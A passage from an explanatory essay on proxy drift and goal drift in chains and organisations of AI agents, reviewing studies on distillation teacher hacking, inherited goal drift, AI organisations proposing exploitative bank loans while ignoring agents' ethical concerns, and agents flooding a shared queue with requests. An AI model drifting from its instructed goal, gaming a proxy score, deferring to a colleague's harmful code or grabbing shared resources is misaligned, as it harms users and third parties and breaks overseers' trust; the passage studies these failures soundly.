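Experiments suggest a correction of a quarter is possible. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, arranged language models in chains of three and asked each one whether voters should recall a particular Taiwanese official, using 32 cases from the 2025 recall campaigns. All three models received the same background material, and the second and third also received the previous model's verdict and reasons. In some runs the first model also saw ten extra comments,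 most on one side.

Comments in favour of recall moved the first model's verdict by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The shift was 0.105 at the second model and 0.078 at the third, 54% smaller than at the first. When a model received a verdict that differed from its own reading of the evidence, it moved the verdict back towards that reading by 24% of the difference on average, and moved it further when the difference was larger.

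How far the later models moved from their own reading also depended on what the previous model passed to them. The average displacement was 0.097 when they received both the verdict and the reasons, 0.067 when they received only the reasons, and 0.021 when they received only the verdict and a confidence rating. Passing on only conclusions could therefore weaken an inherited error, but it might also discard useful reasoning, and Hsu and colleagues did not measure that loss.

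The experiment shows an error being diluted, whereas the earlier derivation showed this happening to the goal. No component in the experiment optimised anything. The question has no agreed answer, so the later models were returning to their own reading of the case, which may not be correct. Without the extra comments, all three models leaned against recall on average. If later components share such a lean, their corrections will pull the chain towards it, and a designer who sees an inherited error shrinking may mistake this for a return to the goal.

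Using different models in one chain may help prevent a shared bias, but the evidence is mixed. A model repeated the previous model's verdict 76% of the time when the two models were the same and 53% when they were different. But no combination of models preserved measurably less of the original shift than the others.

Checks between links are another form of correction. In *EAIR*, 96 of 150 episodes contained a sign that information had changed on the way, and in 60 of those the workflow caught the change before it reached the customer. Removing the time pressure on the agents also reduced errors, but mainly because the agents sent fewer messages. The number of faulty messages sent to customers fell from 9 to 5 in 30 episodes, and the number of correct ones fell from 12 to 8.

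A check at the end of the chain can hide distortion that arises earlier. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* reports that permission checks sharply reduced forbidden actions but left the handover notes as distorted as before. Such a system would appear safe until an agent used the notes for something the checks did not cover.

### Constraints from above

Correction can also come from a higher level. John and colleagues call this a "proxy cascade", by which they mean that a proxy at the top limits how far the proxies below can go wrong, not that failures pile up from level to level.

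They explain it with the same corporation. If the sales department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, the firm loses money and may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to stop the trick. The head of sales, now under pressure to produce real revenue, has a reason to stop staff from making short, useless calls. If nobody acts, the firm fails and its bad proxies disappear with it. Market competition can therefore restrain even a proxy that investors don't know about.

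This is a good reason to doubt that errors must grow with every level of a hierarchy. But the restraint works only through losses that reach the top level. A firm may survive for years with a wasteful sales department if its rivals are just as wasteful. In the helpdesk example, cancelled contracts would eventually reduce the company's income, but by then the customers with hard problems would have left, and the company could not tell why from its accounts.

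The top proxy may also be a poor one. John and colleagues treat profit as an imperfect proxy for prosperity and wellbeing, so a market can keep every department focused on profit while the whole firm does harm. They add that a proxy can be said to fail only relative to the goal of a particular level. Artificial sweeteners, for example, trigger a taste receptor that evolved to detect nutritious sugar. The receptor then fails as a guide to nutrition, but this failure serves the goal of a person who wants sweetness without calories.

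They present the biological side of the idea as a first proposal that needs much more research. In some bird species, females choose males with ornaments so extravagant that the preference may raise the species' risk of extinction. Natural selection limits such preferences, but it may do so by eliminating the species.

### Teacher hacking

Some chains pass on a standard through training. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually because the student is cheaper to run. The teacher's behaviour only approximates what the developer wants, so imitating it is a proxy.

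Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, built a chain in which they could measure the distance to the goal. They used answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, the "oracle", in place of perfect human answers. The oracle answered between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts, depending on the task, and the researchers trained both the teacher and the student on these answers. They then trained the student to match the teacher on 200,000 to 500,000 prompts. The tasks were summarising news, translating from English to German and following instructions.

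The student's distance from the teacher was the proxy, and its distance from the oracle represented the goal. The researchers call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. They saw this on prompts kept out of training, so it differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but not on new data.

With a fixed set of teacher answers and 50 passes through the data, the distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Because a smaller distance is better, this corresponds to the rise and fall in the reward-model experiments. The effect did not appear in the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every pass.

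The variety of the data made a large difference. When the researchers used a fifth of the prompts but collected five answers to each, the student approached the teacher almost exactly as before, but its distance from the oracle was greater. The proxy, the student's distance from the teacher, still gave some warning of teacher hacking in general. With fresh answers, this distance fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but with fixed answers it departed from that line at around the time the hacking began.

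This experiment comes closest of the chain experiments to demonstrating proxy drift. A component optimised a local proxy, and the optimisation moved it steadily away from the goal. However, the result gives only the distance from the goal, not the direction, so it doesn't show whether several students would acquire the same fault. The chain was also short, because no further model learned from the student.

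Later work casts doubt on fresh data as a remedy. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them word by word. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that students trained this way can start repeating themselves. Given repetitive text, the teacher predicts more repetition, so the student's predictions move closer to the teacher's without any improvement in its reasoning. In one test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured divergence between the two models by a factor of 63.

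*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) traces a similar failure to answers the student already gave before training. In one pairing of teacher and student, the answers the teacher scored highest were also the better ones, but in another the teacher gave high scores to some badly flawed answers that were rare at first. Training made these answers common, even when larger models replaced the teacher. Excluding them from training let the student recover, and a student that produced fewer such answers at the start did not collapse.

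In these failures, optimising the teacher's score clearly pushes the student towards repetition. The studies used different models and tasks, so the failures don't directly contradict the 2025 result. But they show that new data protects a student only if the teacher can score it accurately. When the student generates the data, it can produce text that the teacher scores inaccurately.

### Texts passed from model to model

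Small changes can also accumulate without any training. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this 50 times. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each combination they ran 100 chains, five from each of 20 starting texts, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

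They looked for *attractors*, levels towards which the texts moved from many different starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the property at the end of the chain as a function of its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Feeding the final text into another chain of 50 steps would apply the same equation again. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeated application leads to the level *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. As an invented example, suppose the equation describes the years of schooling a reader needs, with *I* = 12 and *s* = 0.2. The attractor is at 15 years, and a text that starts at 10 reaches 14 after one chain and 14.8 after two.

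This has the same form as the equation for a chain with correction, with 1 − *s* in place of λ, although *s* covers 50 steps instead of one. The pull here is towards a level that nobody chose, whereas in the corrected chain it is towards the goal.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to near zero. The attractors were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one, so a precise instruction reduced the effect. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

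A developer who tests models on a single step could choose the wrong model for a long chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step but much more toxic by the ninth.

In the experiment, the texts lost information about the original and changed in a consistent direction. Where an attractor was strong, the last text kept little trace of how positive or difficult the original was, and different originals ended up alike. But no component was optimising a score, so this is not proxy drift. Earlier optimisation may have contributed, since the instruction-trained versions of two models had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts than the versions without that training.

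The sum *nb* can overestimate the drift in a long chain, because a bias may be strong at first and fade as the text approaches the attractor. A chain that has settled may still be far from the goal.

### Inherited goal drift

An AI agent may also take over a task that another agent began, along with a record of everything the first agent did. Researchers call an agent's departure from the objective in its instructions *goal drift*, whatever the cause, so the term is broader than proxy drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one form, in which an agent puts its own role or a temporary subgoal ahead of the overall task.

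*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents inherit such departures from their predecessors. The agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, but received news and messages in favour of reducing emissions instead. No share served both aims. The drift score ran from 0, when an agent put its whole budget in shares that fitted the instructions, to 1, when it put all of it in shares that served the emissions aim.

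Starting from scratch, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reason before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

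In a second test, the agent had instructions to reduce emissions first and return to maximising profit once it had passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase of 32 steps and ten more, and then another model took over for ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of 0 in that time. Most of the others identified the right goal and put each new budget into profitable shares, but they failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

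Here every agent had the goal in its instructions. In the recall experiment, later models undid more than half of an inherited shift, but this result shows that an agent that can see the goal may not correct the drift if it treats its predecessor's conduct as a guide to what it should do. Clearer instructions helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve the goal. A model's general obedience to such instructions poorly predicted whether it would resist inherited drift. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well when a user's message directly contradicted its instructions, but it readily adopted the older model's drift.

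The inherited drift had a consistent direction because the pressure always favoured the environmental shares. But the researchers did not train or select any agent on a local score, so the experiment shows how drift can pass to a new agent, not that optimisation produces it. It also tested only one handover, with ten repetitions per condition and a drifted record from a single run. Testing whether inherited drift grows along a chain would require giving each successor's record to the next agent and comparing the result with a chain in which every agent starts from a clean record.

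## Dividing a task, and the requirements no component is given

In a chain, each component works from what the previous one passed on. A designer can also split the goal and give each component a different part. Even if each component measures its own part perfectly, the system can still fail to meet a requirement that the designer left out of every part.

### Attributes that compete for one resource

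*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. It describes the state of the world with *L* numbers called attributes, each representing something the person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are scarce, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The machine's objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

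Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing extremely hard. As the program optimises, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

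The model has one optimiser, but the same thing can happen with several. Suppose the software company has 10 units of staff time to divide among three attributes of its helpdesk: quick replies, friendly replies and lasting repairs. An attribute that receives *x* units is worth √*x*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best split is an equal one, worth 3 × √3.33 = 5.48.

The company now scores one component on quick replies and another on friendly replies, and nobody is responsible for repairs. Both components can raise their scores by taking time from repairs, and they continue until repairs get no time. If they are equally effective at taking time, each ends up with 5 units of it. Their combined score rises from 3.65 to 4.47, but the true value falls from 5.48 to 4.47 because repairs now contribute nothing.

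The following table shows the whole path for a company that starts with too much time in repairs.

| Units for repairs | Units for each scored attribute | Combined score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.16 | 5.40 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 0 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The true value rises and then falls, as it did in the reward-model experiments, although neither score contains any error. Reducing repairs from 3.33 units to 1 lowers the true value by 0.23, and removing the last unit lowers it by another 0.77, so most of the damage comes at the end. The loss always falls on repairs, so this is drift rather than dilution.

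A third component that worked on repairs and had as much influence as the others would restore the equal split, even though no component would be given the whole goal. If the repairs component had less influence and could keep only one unit, the true value would be 5.24.

### When optimising an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility changes continuously, that every attribute has a minimum value, that raising any attribute uses up some of the resource, and that the optimiser eventually maximises its objective. They prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective. The argument also applies to several components, as long as at least one of them can still take resources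 from the attribute that all their objectives omit.

An omitted attribute may matter so little that driving it to its minimum does little harm. Their second theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which loosely means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

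Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this last proviso matters a great deal. In his example, a state has two attributes, *x* and *y*, and its value is *x* + *y*. Neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. An optimiser that counts only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If it starts with both attributes at 3, the value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with both at 2, the value rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the objective omits *y*. Similarly, in the helpdesk example, if a company began with 9 units in repairs and half a unit in each of the other attributes, its value would rise slightly, from 4.41 to 4.47.

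Neth also considers compactness too strict, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. An incomplete objective can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot reach the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

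The helpdesk satisfies Minimal Balance because the best split gives time to repairs. It satisfies Actual Balance if it starts from the equal split but not if it starts with 9 units in repairs. Actual Balance is more useful to a designer, who can ask whether the company would accept no repairs in exchange for the best possible speed and friendliness.

All these results concern the long run and do not predict how soon the harm begins. Neth notes that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. The company might stop long before the last unit leaves repairs.

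Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, which they also combine. The optimiser can hold omitted attributes constant, or the person can keep changing which attributes the objective includes, always choosing those where an extra unit of resource currently adds the most. If repairs started with 8 units, this would let the two components take time only until the split was equal. Neth objects that it requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall, but admits that this can be hard to notice and that the effects may be delayed.

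### Rewarding the part that one can measure

Economists had found a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills the tests covered.

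In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, the best reward for each unit of effort spent on them is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

*B*₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit on thinking skills. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces *d* units of effort on thinking skills. With *B*₁ = 3, *B*₂ = 4 and *d* = 0.5, the reward should be 1, a third of what the effort on basic skills is worth. With *d* = 0.8, the formula gives −0.2, so the school would have to reward low scores. Because teachers could easily lower scores on purpose, the school would do best to ignore the scores.

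Holmstrom and Milgrom take this further with the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

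This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. A program trained only on a local score has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because nothing else shapes its behaviour. A language model that follows written instructions is closer to the salaried builder.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide tasks between two workers. In their model, each task should have one owner, because rewarding two people for the same task exposes both to errors in its measurement. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest, with weaker incentives. Strong incentives then can't draw effort away from unmeasured work, because the worker who receives them has no such work to do.

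This advice assumes that the employer has a complete list of tasks and can separate them. A factory worker paid by the piece can always save time by taking less care, so output and quality cannot be assigned to different people. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that splitting a task among AI agents tends to help when its parts depend on one another in only a few places, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work.

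Another solution is to give the worker a stake in what the employer can't measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, but managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect that value, but a franchisee benefits from preserving it.

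### The same model alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when AI agents divide a task. The researchers gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", a group of agents that had different roles, communicated and worked towards a common goal. Both used the same language model, which was Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiments. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

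Ten tasks were for an invented consultancy. Each required a business plan for a situation based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client, for example, was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. In the organisation, agents working as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

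Language models from several providers rated each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics questions came from Claude's constitution, a published set of principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal meets Anthropic's standard, which may differ from other views of ethics.

The other two tasks were for a software team. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code. In one, the team built a program to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which false articles attracted more views on average. In the other, the program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home. The researchers scored the finished programs without a judge, by running them on new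 data. The business score was based on views or costs, and the ethics score on false articles or missed sepsis cases.

On average, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. In the consultancy tasks, the single agents' ethics score was 2.92 points higher on the seven-point scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received the top ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In the task about growing a social media company, for example, single agents that produced a plan averaged 6.53 and organisations averaged 3.41.

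According to the bank's request, poorer households and some minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, largely because they extended their loans and paid late fees. In one run, the single agent refused to exploit them and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. The judges gave it 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed finding such customers through low-income postcodes and selling them loans designed for repeated refinancing. Some of its agents raised ethical concerns, but the organisation responded only by planning documents to defend the bank against regulators. The proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

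To check the language-model judges, the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. The human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.57. The human raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how far they would have agreed with one another.

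### Two causes in the transcripts

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two explanations for the gap. One was that dividing the task narrowed each agent's focus. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering them. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed rules against misinformation, such as filtering out sensational headlines. The organisations almost always used a language model without such safeguards.

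The other cause was that agents with concerns failed to change what the others did. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored these agents' emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, agents deferred too readily. One coding agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

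These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts, not from experiments that changed one factor at a time. The researchers did vary the organisation's structure across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the shape of the organisation and the links between agents made little difference. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on the loss of control from level to level that Williamson described.

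### Where the gap shrank or disappeared

The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
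| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both scores rose by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Even in the consultancy, organisations using the newer model occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, such as in the car factory and election tasks. Better training of the individual model can therefore remove most of the problem, but it did not do so reliably.

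Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models did not. Single agents using GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, leaving little room for an organisation to do worse. When the researchers used OpenAI's published standard instead of Claude's constitution, differences appeared in only some scenarios, such as the bank's loans (1.4 points). With GPT-5-mini, organisations often did worse on business because the agents could not format their emails correctly, so that model's results are weak evidence about well-run organisations.

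The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off in the consultancy, though not in the software tasks, where the gaps were much smaller. Language models judged ten of the 12 tasks, and one criterion in the business rubric was whether a proposal had switched to a different or more ethical problem. A single agent that offered the bank a fairer plan could therefore lose business points for the same decision that earned it ethics points. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted, so the results don't show how often organisations would behave worse in ordinary work.

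The single agent may also have been at a disadvantage on the business score, because it only simulated a discussion while the organisation revised its proposal over rounds of email. Some of the organisation's higher business score, and perhaps some of the harm, could come from this longer and more detailed planning rather than from dividing the task.

### Lost information or proxy optimisation

Shen and colleagues gave the agents written instructions and did not train any of them on a score for its part of the work, so the gap may not count as proxy drift. It might instead come from lost information, as when a manager leaves a requirement out of a sub-task and the agent doing the sub-task never learns of the requirement.

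One run of the news task fits this explanation well. One agent in the organisation wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that gave higher priority to articles more likely to be false. Neither saw the other's work. False articles made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent and a limit of 5% in the instructions. The second agent may simply have misunderstood what the ranking was for, since a program that selected suspicious articles for human review would also put the likely false ones first.

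But lost information does not explain every case. Agents in the consultancy received emails about ethical concerns and ignored them, and the bank's proposal included a planned defence against regulators. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for such cases, where a requirement still appears in the instructions or the final explanation but no longer controls what the agents do.

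Lost information also does not explain why business scores rose. If agents had forgotten requirements at random, they would have lost business requirements as well as ethical ones, and both scores should have fallen. It seems more likely that nearly every role served the business goal while few were responsible for ethics. Ethics would then have been in the same position as repairs in the helpdesk example. The agents were given instructions rather than trained on a score, but the instructions still pushed the results in one direction. In the sepsis task, for example, organisations tried a wider range of methods than single agents and found most of the cheapest programs, which also missed the most cases.

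This makes the study good evidence that dividing a task can lead agents to neglect a requirement, but weaker evidence of proxy drift in the strict sense. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) controls information more closely. A subordinate agent sees only the instruction it receives, not the original task or the delegating agent's reasoning. However, in the standard version the delegating agent also works under pressure, such as a deadline, so either the missing context or the pressure could cause a harmful result.

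An experiment could separate the effects of lost information and optimisation by varying them independently. Some organisations would give every agent the full instructions, including the ethical requirements, and others would give each agent only its own sub-task. In each group, some agents would submit their first attempt, and others would make many attempts and keep the one with the best local score. If lost information is the cause, full instructions should close the gap however many attempts the agents make. If optimisation is the cause, the gap should widen with more attempts even when every agent has the full instructions.

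Shen and colleagues' results for different team sizes cannot settle the question. With Opus 4.1, software teams of two, four and eight agents had similar ethics scores, all below the single agent's. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as teams grew. But a larger team can mean both narrower sub-tasks and more attempts at a solution, so either could explain the fall.

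## Components that change the conditions the others were tuned for

A system can fail even if its designer has assigned every requirement to a component and checked each component's proxy against the goal. The check shows how the proxy relates to the goal under present conditions, which include the behaviour of the other components. When that behaviour changes, the proxy can stop tracking the goal even though nobody has changed the proxy or the component that optimises it.

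In the helpdesk example, the average customer rating may have been a good measure of the answering agent while engineers handled the hard tickets. A customer with a lost password knows at once whether a reply has helped. Once the router starts sending database problems to the answering agent, many of the ratings come from customers who can't yet tell, so the average may no longer be a good measure, even though the rating form hasn't changed.

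### Five kinds of interference

Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which an agent that could do well harms its own results because of what other agents do. He lists five kinds:

- In accidental steering, several agents together move the system in a way that at least one of them did not expect, and its proxy then fails.
- In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by fighting over a resource they could have shared.
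- In adversarial optimisation, an opponent seeks out the situations in which the victim's picture of the world is poor.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- In goal co-option, an opponent who controls the computer on which the victim runs changes its reward, its data or its output.

Manheim considers the list complete in principle, but most of his examples have only two parties, and he acknowledges that larger groups may fail in more specific ways. Accidental steering matters most here because it can happen even when one well-meaning designer made all the parts of a system.

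### Ten pushes of 1.5

Manheim describes accidental steering with two small models. In *group over-optimisation*, several components raise the same measure *M*. It equals the goal *G* up to a threshold *a*, and beyond the threshold the relation reverses:

*M* = *G* when *M* ≤ *a*

*M* = *a* − *G* when *M* > *a*

Components can together pass a threshold that none of them could reach alone. Suppose that each of ten components raises the measure by 1.5, and that the relation between the measure and the goal reverses when the measure exceeds 12. One component alone also raises the goal by 1.5. Eight components bring the measure to 12, where the goal is highest. All ten bring the measure to 15, where the goal is 12 − 15 = −3.

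This formula makes the goal drop from 12 to 0 as soon as the measure passes the threshold. In a milder version, the goal would peak at 12 and then fall as fast as it had risen, reaching 9 with all ten components pushing.

In the *catastrophic threshold* model, each component has a variable of its own, *x*ᵢ, and its measure is simply the value of that variable. The goal depends on the sum *S* of all the variables:

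*G* = *b* + *S* when *S* ≤ *T*

*G* = *b* − *S* when *S* > *T*

Here *b* is a constant and *T* is the threshold. The table uses *b* = 0 and *T* = 12.

| Components pushing | Total push | Goal, group over-optimisation | Goal, milder version | Goal, catastrophic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 13.5 | −1.5 | 10.5 | −13.5 |
| 10 | 15 | −3 | 9 | −15 |

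A designer who tested the components one at a time would approve all ten. Looking for a single faulty component afterwards would not help much either, because switching off any one of them leaves the total at 13.5, which is still past the threshold, so the system stays broken.

The catastrophic threshold is harder to notice in advance. Components that share a measure could in principle detect that it has risen to 15, well outside the range the designer tested, but components with separate variables each record an ordinary 1.5. In Manheim's example of overfishing, fishing communities in several regions each see only their local fish, but the whole population collapses once the total catch passes some limit, and it recovers very slowly. Capping each of the ten components at 1.2 would keep the total at 12, but no component could work out that cap from its own data, because the cap depends on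 the threshold and on how many other components are adding to the total.

Manheim adds that uncoordinated agents often find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate factors that no other agent is manipulating yet. If so, optimisation tends to spread components across separate variables, where they are least able to detect their combined effect.

Both models produce the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms. In the first, the optimiser's simplified model leaves out factors that come to dominate under pressure, as in group over-optimisation. In the second, the system crosses into a different regime, as it does at the catastrophic threshold. In the usual case, a single optimiser pushes a proxy very hard. Here many light pushes together create the extreme condition, so a designer who measured the optimisation pressure on each component would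 find nothing alarming.

### Components that behave alike

The ten components pass the threshold only if at least nine of them push at the same time. If each pushes with probability one half, independently of the rest, the chance of passing is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. If all ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 50%. The average total is 7.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

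Copies of one language model seem to behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything they thought impressive, and more than half chose a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

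This similarity had worse effects when the agents shared a resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that each polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Manheim's model of competition for resources, which he lists under coordination failure, suggests why an agent might send more requests. In the model, each agent's share of a resource equals its share of the total bids. Suppose ten agents each send 10 requests for 100 slots, and each gets 10 slots. An agent that doubles its requests gets 20/110 of the slots, or about 18. If all ten double their requests, each is back to 10 slots and the system handles twice the traffic, but sending even more requests still looks worthwhile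 to each agent. If handling requests also takes bandwidth away from the jobs, there are fewer slots to share.

The experiment comes close to the strict definition of proxy drift, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through and the result was bad for all of them. But Anthropic describes it in only a few sentences, with figures for one run, and doesn't say how many agents took part or how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted. This makes it hard to judge how much harm the flood of requests did. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than these did, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how cooperative the underlying model is.

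Manheim expected more sophisticated agents to cause more failures of this general kind. Another of Anthropic's experiments gives some reason to doubt that. Groups of agents spent 12 hours writing a fantasy game in a shared codebase. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the final program fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80. The agents made conflicting edits to the same files and abandoned many of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 had similar success even though its agents worked on one another's files. The newer models were better at avoiding conflicts, but all the games were poor.

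### Trained alone, deployed together

Components can also disrupt one another because each learned its task alone, so the presence of the others is a new condition. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare a designer's intended specification for the whole system with the local specifications given to the agents. They call it emergence when the agents meet every local specification and the system still fails the global one. Splitting the global specification into local ones is an approximation, and each agent then learns a behaviour that only roughly meets its own.

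Researchers built two small grid worlds to show how components can change the conditions that others were tuned for. Two agents lost a point for every step and gained 50 for every target they reached, and the designer wanted the pair to reach all the targets in as few steps as possible. Some agents planned a short route in advance, and others learned by reinforcement. Each agent planned or learned alone before the researchers put the two together, as a factory might combine robots from different suppliers.

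In one world, coins lie along a quarter circle. Both agents head for the same coin, and the one that starts four steps closer takes it. The other arrives too late every time and follows the first agent round the curve without collecting anything. The pair needs 20 steps, exactly the length of the first agent's own route, so the second agent saves no time. The same thing happened in 15 of 20 layouts with randomly placed coins.

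In the other world, each agent has to reach a target in the opposite room, and only one door connects the rooms. Both agents start at the same distance from the door, arrive together and block each other. Neither reaches its target before the run ends after 30 steps, although either would have succeeded alone.

The local specifications have the same gap in both worlds because neither takes the other agent into account. The gap adds a few steps in one world but makes the whole task fail in the other. The size of the omission is therefore a poor guide to its harm, which depends on what the agents share. Altmann and colleagues solved both problems by adjusting the local rewards or what the agents could observe, but they had already seen the failures and knew what to correct.

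These failures also stay the same size. The agents have finished learning, so the slower agent wastes as many steps on the hundredth run as on the first. An error can grow only if each component responds to what the others did last.

### The two programs that priced a book

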